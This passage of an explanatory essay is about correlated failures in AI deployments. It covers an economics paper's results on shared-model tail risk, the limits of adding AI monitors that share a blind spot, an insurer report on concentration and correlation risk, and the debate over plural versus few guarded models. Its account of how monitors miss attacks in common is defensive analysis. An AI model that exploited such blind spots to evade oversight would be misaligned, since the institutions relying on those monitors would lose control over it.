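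The theory concerns mistakes about ordinary applicants, not people looking for mistakes. An attacker can search for inputs that the training data lacked and send them repeatedly, so a case that is rare in the theory may be common in an attack. Tests of digit classifiers by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues support this concern, since starting training from different random numbers protected a pool of classifiers less than using different data, methods and designs.

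Cost is another obstacle to using several different models. Training twenty large language models from scratch would be too expensive for an application such as hotel purchasing. Fine-tuning copies of one base model separately is much cheaper, but it can leave the base model's flaws in every version.

### What more monitors can add

Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, treat a shared model as a risk that a bank can't remove by running more agents. Their paper is preliminary and expresses only their own views.

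They measure this with expected shortfall, the average loss in some fixed share of the worst outcomes. Suppose a million copies of one model have a 1 percent chance of all failing together. In the worst 1 percent of outcomes, the bank loses all million copies, and if it ran ten million, it would lose all of those. If each of the million copies instead had an independent 1 percent chance of failing, the bank would lose an average of about 1.03 percent of the copies in the worst 1 percent of outcomes. According to Nagaraj and Lee, dividing up the network of agents and using models to which an exploit does not transfer can limit contagion between agents. To lower the loss from the common flaw itself, a bank has to prevent the failure or stop depending on the shared model.

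They similarly conclude that if a bank uses AI monitors to watch its agents, adding more monitors cannot reduce the rate of missed violations below a certain minimum. Suppose each monitor misses 10 percent of attacks, and 2 percent of attacks get past all of them because the monitors share a blind spot. If their other misses are independent, three monitors together miss 2.05 percent of attacks and ten miss 2.00 percent. With no shared blind spot, three would miss only 0.1 percent. After the first three, adding one monitor of a different kind that caught half of the shared misses would catch more of the remaining attacks than adding any number of the same kind.

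This result is theoretical and the paper's numbers are illustrative, so it doesn't establish how large the shared blind spot is for any real set of monitors. AI graders tend to favor models that make mistakes like their own, which is a reason to expect some shared blind spot, but grading exam answers is quite different from watching for fraud in a bank.

Nagaraj and Lee also prove that only prevention can keep irreversible harm within a strict limit, however much monitoring is added. The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens. That assumption fails when a bank can hold a large transfer for an hour while someone checks it, so monitoring is useful there. When the action can't wait, as in fast trading, they advise removing the dangerous power from the agent. Future attackers can't use a power the agent doesn't have, however capable they are, so this protection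 doesn't need to keep improving as detection does.

### The policy dispute

Insurers have reason to worry about shared flaws, since they may have to pay every victim at once. Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen published a report on the problem, *The AI resilience challenge*, on November 23, 2026. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that failures could spread across businesses and entire industries.

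Cueto describes two separate risks, concentration and correlation. Concentration means that many organizations depend on the same provider, model or infrastructure, so one disruption affects them all. Correlation means that apparently separate systems fail in similar ways because they have similar data, designs or decision rules. Correlation is harder to notice, and may become visible only through a pattern of claims, complaints or lawsuits at unconnected companies. An insurer could count its customers' AI suppliers and still be badly wrong about its exposure. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) explains that claims could cluster even among businesses in different markets.

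The evidence is expert opinion from 50 interviews, 36 of them with Zurich's own executives. The report sorts risks into four zones by how well people understand them and how widely losses could spread, from limited, understandable errors to systemic losses that nobody can estimate. But as Netzwoche's *HSG und Zurich warnen vor schwer erkennbaren KI-Risiken* (2026) points out, the zones are only conceptual and come with no probabilities of failure. The software company can't use them to work out whether two models have half a point of risk in common or none.

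Its advice is mostly about coping with failure, however many models a company uses. Companies should trace their dependencies beyond their direct suppliers, make someone accountable for each system and limit what the systems may do. They should also test whether staff can override an AI decision, switch to another system or carry on without AI, because an untested alternative may turn out to run on the same model.

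The split-fleet example shows why an insurer and its customers might want different things. Suppose an insurer covers all 2,000 hotels and has reserves for 1,000 claims. Its chance of bankruptcy is 1 percent if they all use A, but only 0.03 percent if half use B and the flaws are independent. Yet the hotels on B face three times the risk they would on A, so each would be better off switching. The insurer would have to reward them for staying, or charge the others for the risk of failing together. This is an example of Felten's externality. Nagaraj and Lee likewise find that institutions left to themselves spend too little on prevention because some of the benefit goes to others, which they see as a case for regulation. They recommend limiting dependence on any single foundation model before problems occur.

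The Zurich report lists rising insurance premiums, lower coverage limits, new exclusions and stricter demands for documentation as possible early warnings that the danger is growing. According to an August report by Reuters, which Cueto cites, Beazley, QBE, MSIG and other insurers were for the most part spelling out what their current cyber cover means for AI, and were not adding exclusions. The Zurich report also suggests that governments may have to share the cost of the very largest losses, as some do for terrorism and natural disasters.

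Some advocates of many AIs worry instead about concentrated power. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, Naam (2026) argues that this is the greatest risk from AI, and that tight control of the technology could itself lead to totalitarian rule. Naam, a technologist and novelist born in Egypt under a dictatorship, considers several competing companies much safer than one, and also wants models whose weights anyone can download. Naam argues that broad access would let defenders use AI to secure computer systems, and that developers could use "each other's AIs, to check each other's AIs".

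That last proposal depends on the AIs having different blind spots, and competition alone doesn't guarantee this, because rival developers train on similar text and sometimes on output from one another's models. Open-weight models add variety, but attackers can practice on them undetected, and fixes are harder to distribute. Naam's argument about power would still hold even if every model had the same flaws.

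Others want a few models under close guard, a view that Naam attributes to many thinkers on AI safety. The security argument resembles what Birman and Schneider told the Air Force about configuration, that experts can protect one thing thoroughly while many less expert teams will make mistakes. It is strongest when a single breach is enough to cause the harm. Suppose that any advanced model could help someone start an epidemic if its safeguards failed, and that each developer has an independent 1 percent chance of such a failure. The risk of at least one failure is 1 percent with one developer and 9.6 percent with ten. Nine other models with working safeguards would not undo the epidemic, though they might help to treat it.

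Naam accepts part of this reasoning, and said the preference for many AIs would change in a world where a model "by itself could pose a material extinction risk". So the two sides disagree partly about which kind of harm advanced models can do. They also disagree about how well developers would guard their models. The calculation gives the single developer the same 1 percent risk as each of the ten, but a developer without rivals might be more or less careful. If it abused its position, there would be no other AI of similar strength to oppose it.

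A government could restrict the few most dangerous models and let businesses choose among many ordinary ones, since a hotel's purchasing agent does not raise the question of extinction. But the model that orders towels for 2,000 hotels may also be able to find flaws in a bank's software, so a rule that limits who can hold such a model also leaves the hotels fewer models to choose from.
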